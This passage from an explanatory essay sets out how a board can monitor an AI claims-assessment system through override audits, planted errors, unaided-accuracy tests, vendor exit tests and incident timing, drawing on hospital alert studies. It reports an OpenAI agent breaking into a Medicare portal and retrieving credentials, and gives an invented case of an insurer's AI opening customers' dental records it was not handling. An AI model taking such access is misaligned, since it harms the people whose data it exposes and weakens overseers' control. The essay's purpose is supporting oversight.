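| Days short at the last exit test | 10 | 10 | one test |
| Slowest incident | 23 days to discover, 4 more to give notice | none found | full count |

The reverse of the page explains where each figure comes from and who answers for it:

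| Line | Definition | Data source | Owner | Independent checker | Question after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | AI fees and assessors' pay ÷ claims | Accounts, payroll | Finance director | External auditor | Did costs fall because people check less? |
| Accuracy | Share of recommendations that experts judge right | Expert review of overrides and of a sample of the rest | Chief information officer | Outside claims experts | Did the AI change, or did the claims? |
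| Override quality | Precision, catch rate and net change in errors | Same review | Head of claims | Same experts, who don't know which assessor decided | Are staff checking less, or is there less to catch? |
| Planted errors | Share of deliberately wrong recommendations that assessors changed | Test log | Head of claims | Internal audit, which chooses the cases | Did staff recognise the test cases? |
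| Escalations | Share of accepted recommendations that a senior assessor should have seen; share of escalated cases answered within a day | Same sample, queue records | Head of claims | Internal audit | Did the rule for escalating change, or are staff too busy? |
| Unaided accuracy | Share of closed claims that assessors decide correctly without AI | Quarterly test | Head of training | Outside experts, who set the answers | Were the claims and the people comparable? |
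| Vendor dependence | Days needed to switch − days of notice | Exit test, contract | Chief information officer | Internal audit, which watches the test | Has the supplier, model or contract changed since the test? |
| Incidents | Days from event to discovery, and from discovery to notice | Incident register | Chief risk officer | Internal audit | Who found it, and where else did they look? |

The chief information officer, who chose the AI, is responsible for two of these lines but checks none of them. The exit test deserves more of the meeting than the four-point fall in unaided accuracy, though directors will probably notice the fall first. Moving to another supplier would take 10 days longer than the contract's notice period, and management has left that gap open for two quarters. This quarter's falls in accuracy, catch rate and unaided performance could all be due to chance.

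### Twelve errors in 400

The experts review all 300 overrides, so the figures of 200 right and 100 wrong are counts, not estimates. The other 9,700 recommendations, which the assessors accepted, are too many to review. Internal audit therefore draws a random sample of 400 of them after the quarter ends, and the experts find 12 errors, or 3%. This rate is an estimate, because another random sample of 400 might have contained 8 errors or 17.

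The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate how far such a share could be from the truth. With p as the share found in the sample, n as the sample size, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

- Limits = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.03 and n = 400, the Wilson limits are about 1.7% and 5.2%. A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), would give 1.3% to 4.7%, but it works badly when errors are rare. If the experts found no errors, it would put both limits at zero, while the Wilson interval would run from zero to about 0.95%, or 92 errors in 9,700.

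The rest follows by multiplication and addition:

| | Lower limit | Estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate among accepted recommendations | 1.7% | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| Errors that staff accepted | 167 | 291 | 501 |
| All AI errors, with the 200 corrected | 367 | 491 | 701 |
| Error catch rate | 54% | 41% | 29% |
| Errors left, with the 100 introduced | 267 | 391 | 601 |

The assessors caught between 29% and 54% of the AI's errors, and this audit can't show whether the share was a third or a half. But in every column they removed 100 more errors than they added, because that figure depends only on the overrides, and the experts reviewed all of those. The board can therefore be fairly sure that the human review helps, but much less sure how many errors it misses.

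An audit of 1,600 cases with the same error rate would narrow the range to between 34% and 48%. The insurer could also combine four quarterly audits of 400 cases, as long as neither the AI nor the mix of claims changed much during the year. The catch rate appears to have fallen from 44% last quarter to 41%, but those audits found only 10 and 12 errors, so the change is no reason to question anyone.

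### What hospitals learned from reviewing overrides

These calculations assume that the experts recognise wrong decisions. Hospitals have reviewed overrides for longer than most companies, because their prescribing software warns doctors about risks such as allergies and records whether they prescribe the drug anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

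In one of the 23 studies, by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital that tracked only override rates would have treated the two types of alert alike. The insurer's 67% precision could likewise be an average of very good decisions on fillings and poor ones on implants, so management should split it by type of claim, even if the board sees only the total.

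In these studies, "appropriate" meant that the doctor's reason was acceptable under the guidelines. Only 5 of the 23 examined whether patients came to harm. An insurer, too, can judge an assessor more fairly on what the file contained at the time than on what emerged later.

The recorded reason isn't enough to make that judgement. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of alerts about drug interactions, doctors most often chose the reason "will monitor as recommended", and they typed an explanation for only 3.6% of overrides. Reviewers found 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate. (The article calls this over a third, but it is 32%.)

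*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes a review procedure that an insurer could copy. The alerts concerned drugs that can damage the kidneys. The researchers sampled 300 overrides, 200 of them from frequent overriders. One researcher used written criteria to check each override against the patient's record, a senior doctor reviewed it again, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements. None of them knew how often a particular doctor overrode alerts. Oversampling frequent overriders is a good way to find bad habits, but a company that did this would have to reweight the results before reporting them to its board, because frequent overriders would account for a larger share of the sample than of all overrides.

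Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

- Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two experts each consider 200 of the insurer's 300 overrides right. By chance alone they would agree on about 56% of cases. If they agree on 288 cases (96%), kappa is 0.91, and precision lies between 65% and 69% however they settle the other 12. If they agree on only 240, kappa is 0.55, and precision could be anywhere from 57% to 77%. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, so expert review can be consistent. But experts can agree and still be wrong, for example if both rely on the same outdated guideline.

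Expert mistakes matter most in the audit of accepted recommendations, where real errors are rare. An expert who wrongly faults 1% of the sound decisions in a sample of 400 adds about 4 false errors. If 4 of the 12 recorded errors were false, the estimated catch rate would be 51% instead of 41%. A second expert should therefore read every file that the first one faults and some that the first one passes. Both should decide each claim before seeing what the AI recommended, since experts are as open to automation bias as anyone else.

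A few hospital studies also reviewed the alerts that doctors followed. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* covered 200 overridden alerts and 182 accepted ones, and found only 28 of the 382 clinically relevant. Even if all 28 were among the accepted alerts, doctors would still have followed 154 irrelevant ones, or 85% of those they accepted. The researchers chose 20 medicines whose alerts doctors often overrode, so alerts in general are probably more useful. Still, reviewing only the overrides would not have shown how often doctors followed irrelevant alerts.

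Sometimes the software is at fault. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists checked 647 alerts and rated the content of 17.3% as inappropriate, for instance because it wasn't based on evidence. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding false alarms can become a habit, so that clinicians miss true warnings as well. If the insurer's AI performs badly for a month, the insurer's assessors may still distrust it after the supplier has fixed it.

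The log of overrides needs checking too. For *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, researchers checked 65 overridden alerts by hand and found that the records agreed for 88% of them. The rest didn't match because some alerts were missing from the patient's chart. A similar error rate would leave about 36 of the insurer's 300 overrides in doubt. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a program inferred overrides from what doctors did after each alert. For example, if a doctor ordered both drugs named in an interaction alert, the program counted an override. A doctor and a nurse then tested these rules on a sample of overridden and accepted alerts of each type. A company whose software doesn't connect people's decisions to the AI's recommendations could start the same way.

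### Planted errors

The insurer can also measure the catch rate directly by giving assessors recommendations that it knows are wrong. Internal audit takes 60 closed claims with well-established answers, reverses the AI's recommendation on each, and mixes them into the quarter's work. The assessors change 27 of the 60 recommendations, or 45%. These claims are not part of the 10,000, and the software blocks the decisions on them before any letter or payment goes out.

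Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, propose something similar for training, with exercises that deliberately include plausible errors. They also suggest varying how reliable the AI's advice is, so that people practise deciding when to look further. They haven't tested whether this improves decisions at work.

Planting errors takes less work than an audit because nobody has to search for them, but they are hard to make realistic. The AI's real mistakes tend to occur where the evidence is confusing, while a reversed recommendation on a simple claim may be obvious. If staff catch 60% of planted errors and the insurer assumes they catch the same share of real ones, it will estimate that the AI made 333 errors (200 ÷ 60%) and that staff missed 133. The audit's estimate was that staff missed at least about 167. In that case the planted errors were probably too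 easy, and the insurer should trust the audit.

The test has other limits. With sixty cases, the range is 33% to 58%, hardly narrower than the audit's. Assessors may recognise old claims and warn each other. If the company plants too many errors, staff will expect them and take more care than usual, but here the planted cases add only 0.6% to the workload, few enough to avoid that. The test also doesn't measure how often staff reverse a sound recommendation, so an assessor who overrode everything would get a perfect score.

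### A four-point fall in unaided accuracy

Each quarter the 25 assessors decide 20 closed claims each with the AI switched off, or 500 decisions in all. Last quarter they got 420 right (84%), and this quarter 400 (80%). For two separate groups of n decisions, the margin of error for the difference is:

- Margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 84%, 80% and n = 500, the margin of error is 4.8 percentage points, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 8.8 points to a rise of 0.8. Even if the assessors' skill hadn't changed, a difference of at least 4 points in either direction would occur about one time in ten.

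Skill may still have fallen. A real loss of 4 points is the most likely single value, but the test is too small to confirm it. The insurer would need about 1,440 decisions each quarter to have an 80% chance of detecting such a fall. Waiting for more quarters of data is usually cheaper than enlarging the test. If accuracy had been 84% for two quarters and then 80% for two, each figure would rest on 1,000 decisions, the margin of error on the difference would be 3.4 points, and chance alone would rarely produce a 4-point fall.

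The calculation treats the 500 decisions as independent. If different assessors took the test each quarter, and some were better than others, the margin would be wider, because the company learns less about the team from 20 decisions by one person than from 20 by different people. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between one person's results, the 500 decisions would give only as much information as about 256 independent ones, and the margin would grow to 6.6 points. Testing the same people each time avoids most of this problem, but new recruits then need separate figures.

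The sets of claims also have to be equally difficult. A harder set could lower the score by 4 points without any loss of skill, but reusing the same claims would let staff remember the answers. The insurer could randomly divide a large pool of claims into several sets and rotate them so that no assessor sees the same set twice in two years.

Liu and colleagues recommend periodic unaided tasks, particularly for less experienced workers, to find out whether the AI is helping them learn or hiding a loss of skill. If the fall came entirely from five newer assessors, their accuracy would have dropped by 20 points, with no change among the other twenty. The head of training should check for this pattern now, even though the board has no reason to act yet.

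### How long an incident takes to reach the people affected

The last line of the page covers events outside normal claims work. In this invented quarter, the AI opened the dental records of 14 customers whose claims it wasn't handling. The insurer discovered this after 23 days and told the customers 4 days later. A real incident in Australia shows why the insurer should record these two periods separately.

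In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and opened non-public files. It was researching spending on medicines as part of a training and evaluation exercise, and was running without the full safeguards of the company's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages released in parliament. Dates are in Australian time; in the United States the breach took place on 18 June.

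| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
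| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August and counts 84 days from breach to notice, which combines an American date with an Australian one.

OpenAI found the breach because it was searching its past training and evaluation runs after the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that never searches for old incidents will have no late discoveries to report, so the board should ask what management searched during the quarter, especially when the incident line reads "none found". A thorough search may make that line look worse for a while because it turns up old incidents.

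ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the four weeks between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". Despite the wait, the emailed notice was inaccurate. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had retrieved some, in a statement that IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces. Both the email and the statement reported no access to individual patients' records.

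There is a trade-off between reporting an incident quickly and analysing it first. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane explains that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know at once. He concedes that OpenAI should have been much faster but does not commit to a deadline. For the insurer, a short notice within a few days, corrected later, would be better than four weeks of silence because customers can take precautions in the meantime.

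The clock should also run until somebody responsible has read the notice. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, and nearly 36 hours passed before the security team saw the message. Between July 2019 and June 2025, the agency itself processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, a report on an audit by the Australian National Audit Office. The share of incidents handled on time is a useful figure for an organisation with many incidents, but if there are only one or two a quarter, the board can read the dates instead.

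Australian law let the AI companies decide whether to notify. In November the government accepted all the recommendations of a review of the case. The government plans to create a regulator and make reporting mandatory through a bill due in 2027, as Jose reported in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review only recommends that officials consider reporting deadlines and creates no duty yet. Until a deadline exists, a board has to set its own.

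### Objections

Most of this is management's work, and some directors will object that all of it is. A board can't tell whether an assessor should have refused a crown, and it shouldn't discuss individual overrides. But boards already decide how much risk and expense the company accepts, and an exit test that falls short of the notice period raises that question. The objection is stronger for a company with forty AI systems, since no board will read forty such pages. The board could reserve the full page for the few systems whose errors would seriously harm customers, and hear about the others only when a figure crosses a limit.

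Limits can encourage gaming. A target like the one naviHealth reportedly set would make an override rate meaningless, and measures of override quality can be gamed too. Suppose the insurer pays a bonus for precision above 80%. The assessors could drop their doubtful overrides and make only 100, of which 90 are right. Precision would rise from 67% to 90%, but the catch rate would fall from 40% to 18% of the 500 errors in the original example. There would then be 420 errors left instead of 400, so the insurer would have paid a bonus for a worse result. Nobody's pay should depend on these lines, and a crossed limit should lead to a question rather than a penalty.

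A limit can also be too sensitive. If eight figures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm every quarter and vary independently, the board has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter and an 81% chance over a year. Management would soon be explaining changes that were random. With a 1% chance for each figure, the quarterly risk falls to about 8%, but the board would notice real changes later. That delay is acceptable for a slow process such as loss of skill, but the board should hear about each serious incident as it happens.

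A page on which every line is within its limit can also reassure people too much. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) discuss the same criticism of ethics checklists, that they can encourage a "tick-box" approach in which people think completing the list guarantees compliance. Prégent and Grinbaum respond by having people debate the questions in groups. A board could spend ten minutes each quarter discussing one line, chosen by a director rather than management.

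Staff may reasonably feel watched, particularly when errors are planted. Young would measure only teams, because scoring individuals would turn the method into surveillance and destroy the trust that honest data depend on. He also wants a minimum group size. He is a consultant proposing a product-like method, so he has a reason to make it easy for employers to accept, but his argument is sound. The drug interaction study also supports it, since 60% of the doctors had made three or more inappropriate overrides. A problem this widespread calls for better alerts or training, and a list of names would add little.

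Team figures can hide differences between individuals, however. The bail study found large differences between judges, and an assessor who needs help won't get it if nobody may look at her decisions. The insurer could let her supervisor discuss the experts' findings with her, while keeping individual results out of the board's papers and pay decisions. It should tell staff in advance that some cases are tests. This may make them somewhat more careful and distort the figure a little, but they are likely to react much worse if they discover the tests themselves.

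The cost of collection is a stronger objection. If experts need 20 minutes per reading, reading 700 files once and 200 of them a second time takes 300 hours. The unaided test takes another 100 hours at 12 minutes per decision. At $60 an hour, the total is $24,000 a quarter, not counting the exit test and the planted errors. Handling the claims themselves costs $120,000, so measurement would add a fifth to the cost of the process, which few managers would happily accept.

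Whether the measurements pay for themselves depends on what they prevent. Suppose each error costs the insurer $500, and the assessors' results could decline from Team A's level to Team B's. That would leave 280 more errors a quarter, at a cost of $140,000, so the measurements would pay for themselves if they prevented one such quarter in about every six. If the decline would otherwise go unnoticed for a year, preventing one every six years would be enough. An insurer that considers even this unlikely could run the unaided test twice a year and audit 200 accepted recommendations a quarter, though it would then have to combine the audit results over several quarters. None of this is worth buying for a system that drafts marketing letters.

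Another objection, and a correct one, is that a better AI changes every baseline. Suppose a new version makes 200 errors in 10,000 instead of 500. The assessors still catch 40% of them, or 80, and reverse 100 sound recommendations. Their precision drops from 67% to 44%, and their overrides now add a net 20 errors instead of removing a net 100. As with the rebuilt credit score, this drop doesn't mean the assessors have become careless. The sensible response is to stop routine review of claims that the new version rarely gets wrong.

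The audit also becomes less informative. With 120 errors among 9,820 accepted recommendations, a sample of 400 would contain about 5 errors, and the catch rate could be anywhere from 22% to 60%. When the supplier changes the model, the insurer should therefore mark a break in the series and run both versions on the same set of old claims, if the supplier still offers the earlier one. Unaided accuracy doesn't depend on the AI's version, so the insurer can keep comparing it across the break. It can do the same with results on planted errors if their difficulty stays the same.

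None of this evidence shows that a company does better when its directors see the page. Poly and colleagues reviewed prescribers' decisions, Young describes his thresholds as unvalidated, and the studies of judges, customer service and colonoscopy measured the people doing the work. These studies support measuring override quality and unaided performance, but it is a matter of judgement whether the figures should go to the board or stay with a competent head of claims. The main reason to send them to the board is that the head of claims may not want to disclose bad ones.

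An insurance group with 20 regional companies, each with its own board, could test this. It could collect the same data in all of them, show the full page to ten boards chosen at random, and show the other ten only cost and accuracy. After two years it could compare the errors that remained after review. With 20 companies, the test could detect only a large effect. Management in the second group would also have to go without the figures, or the test would measure only the effect of showing them to the board.
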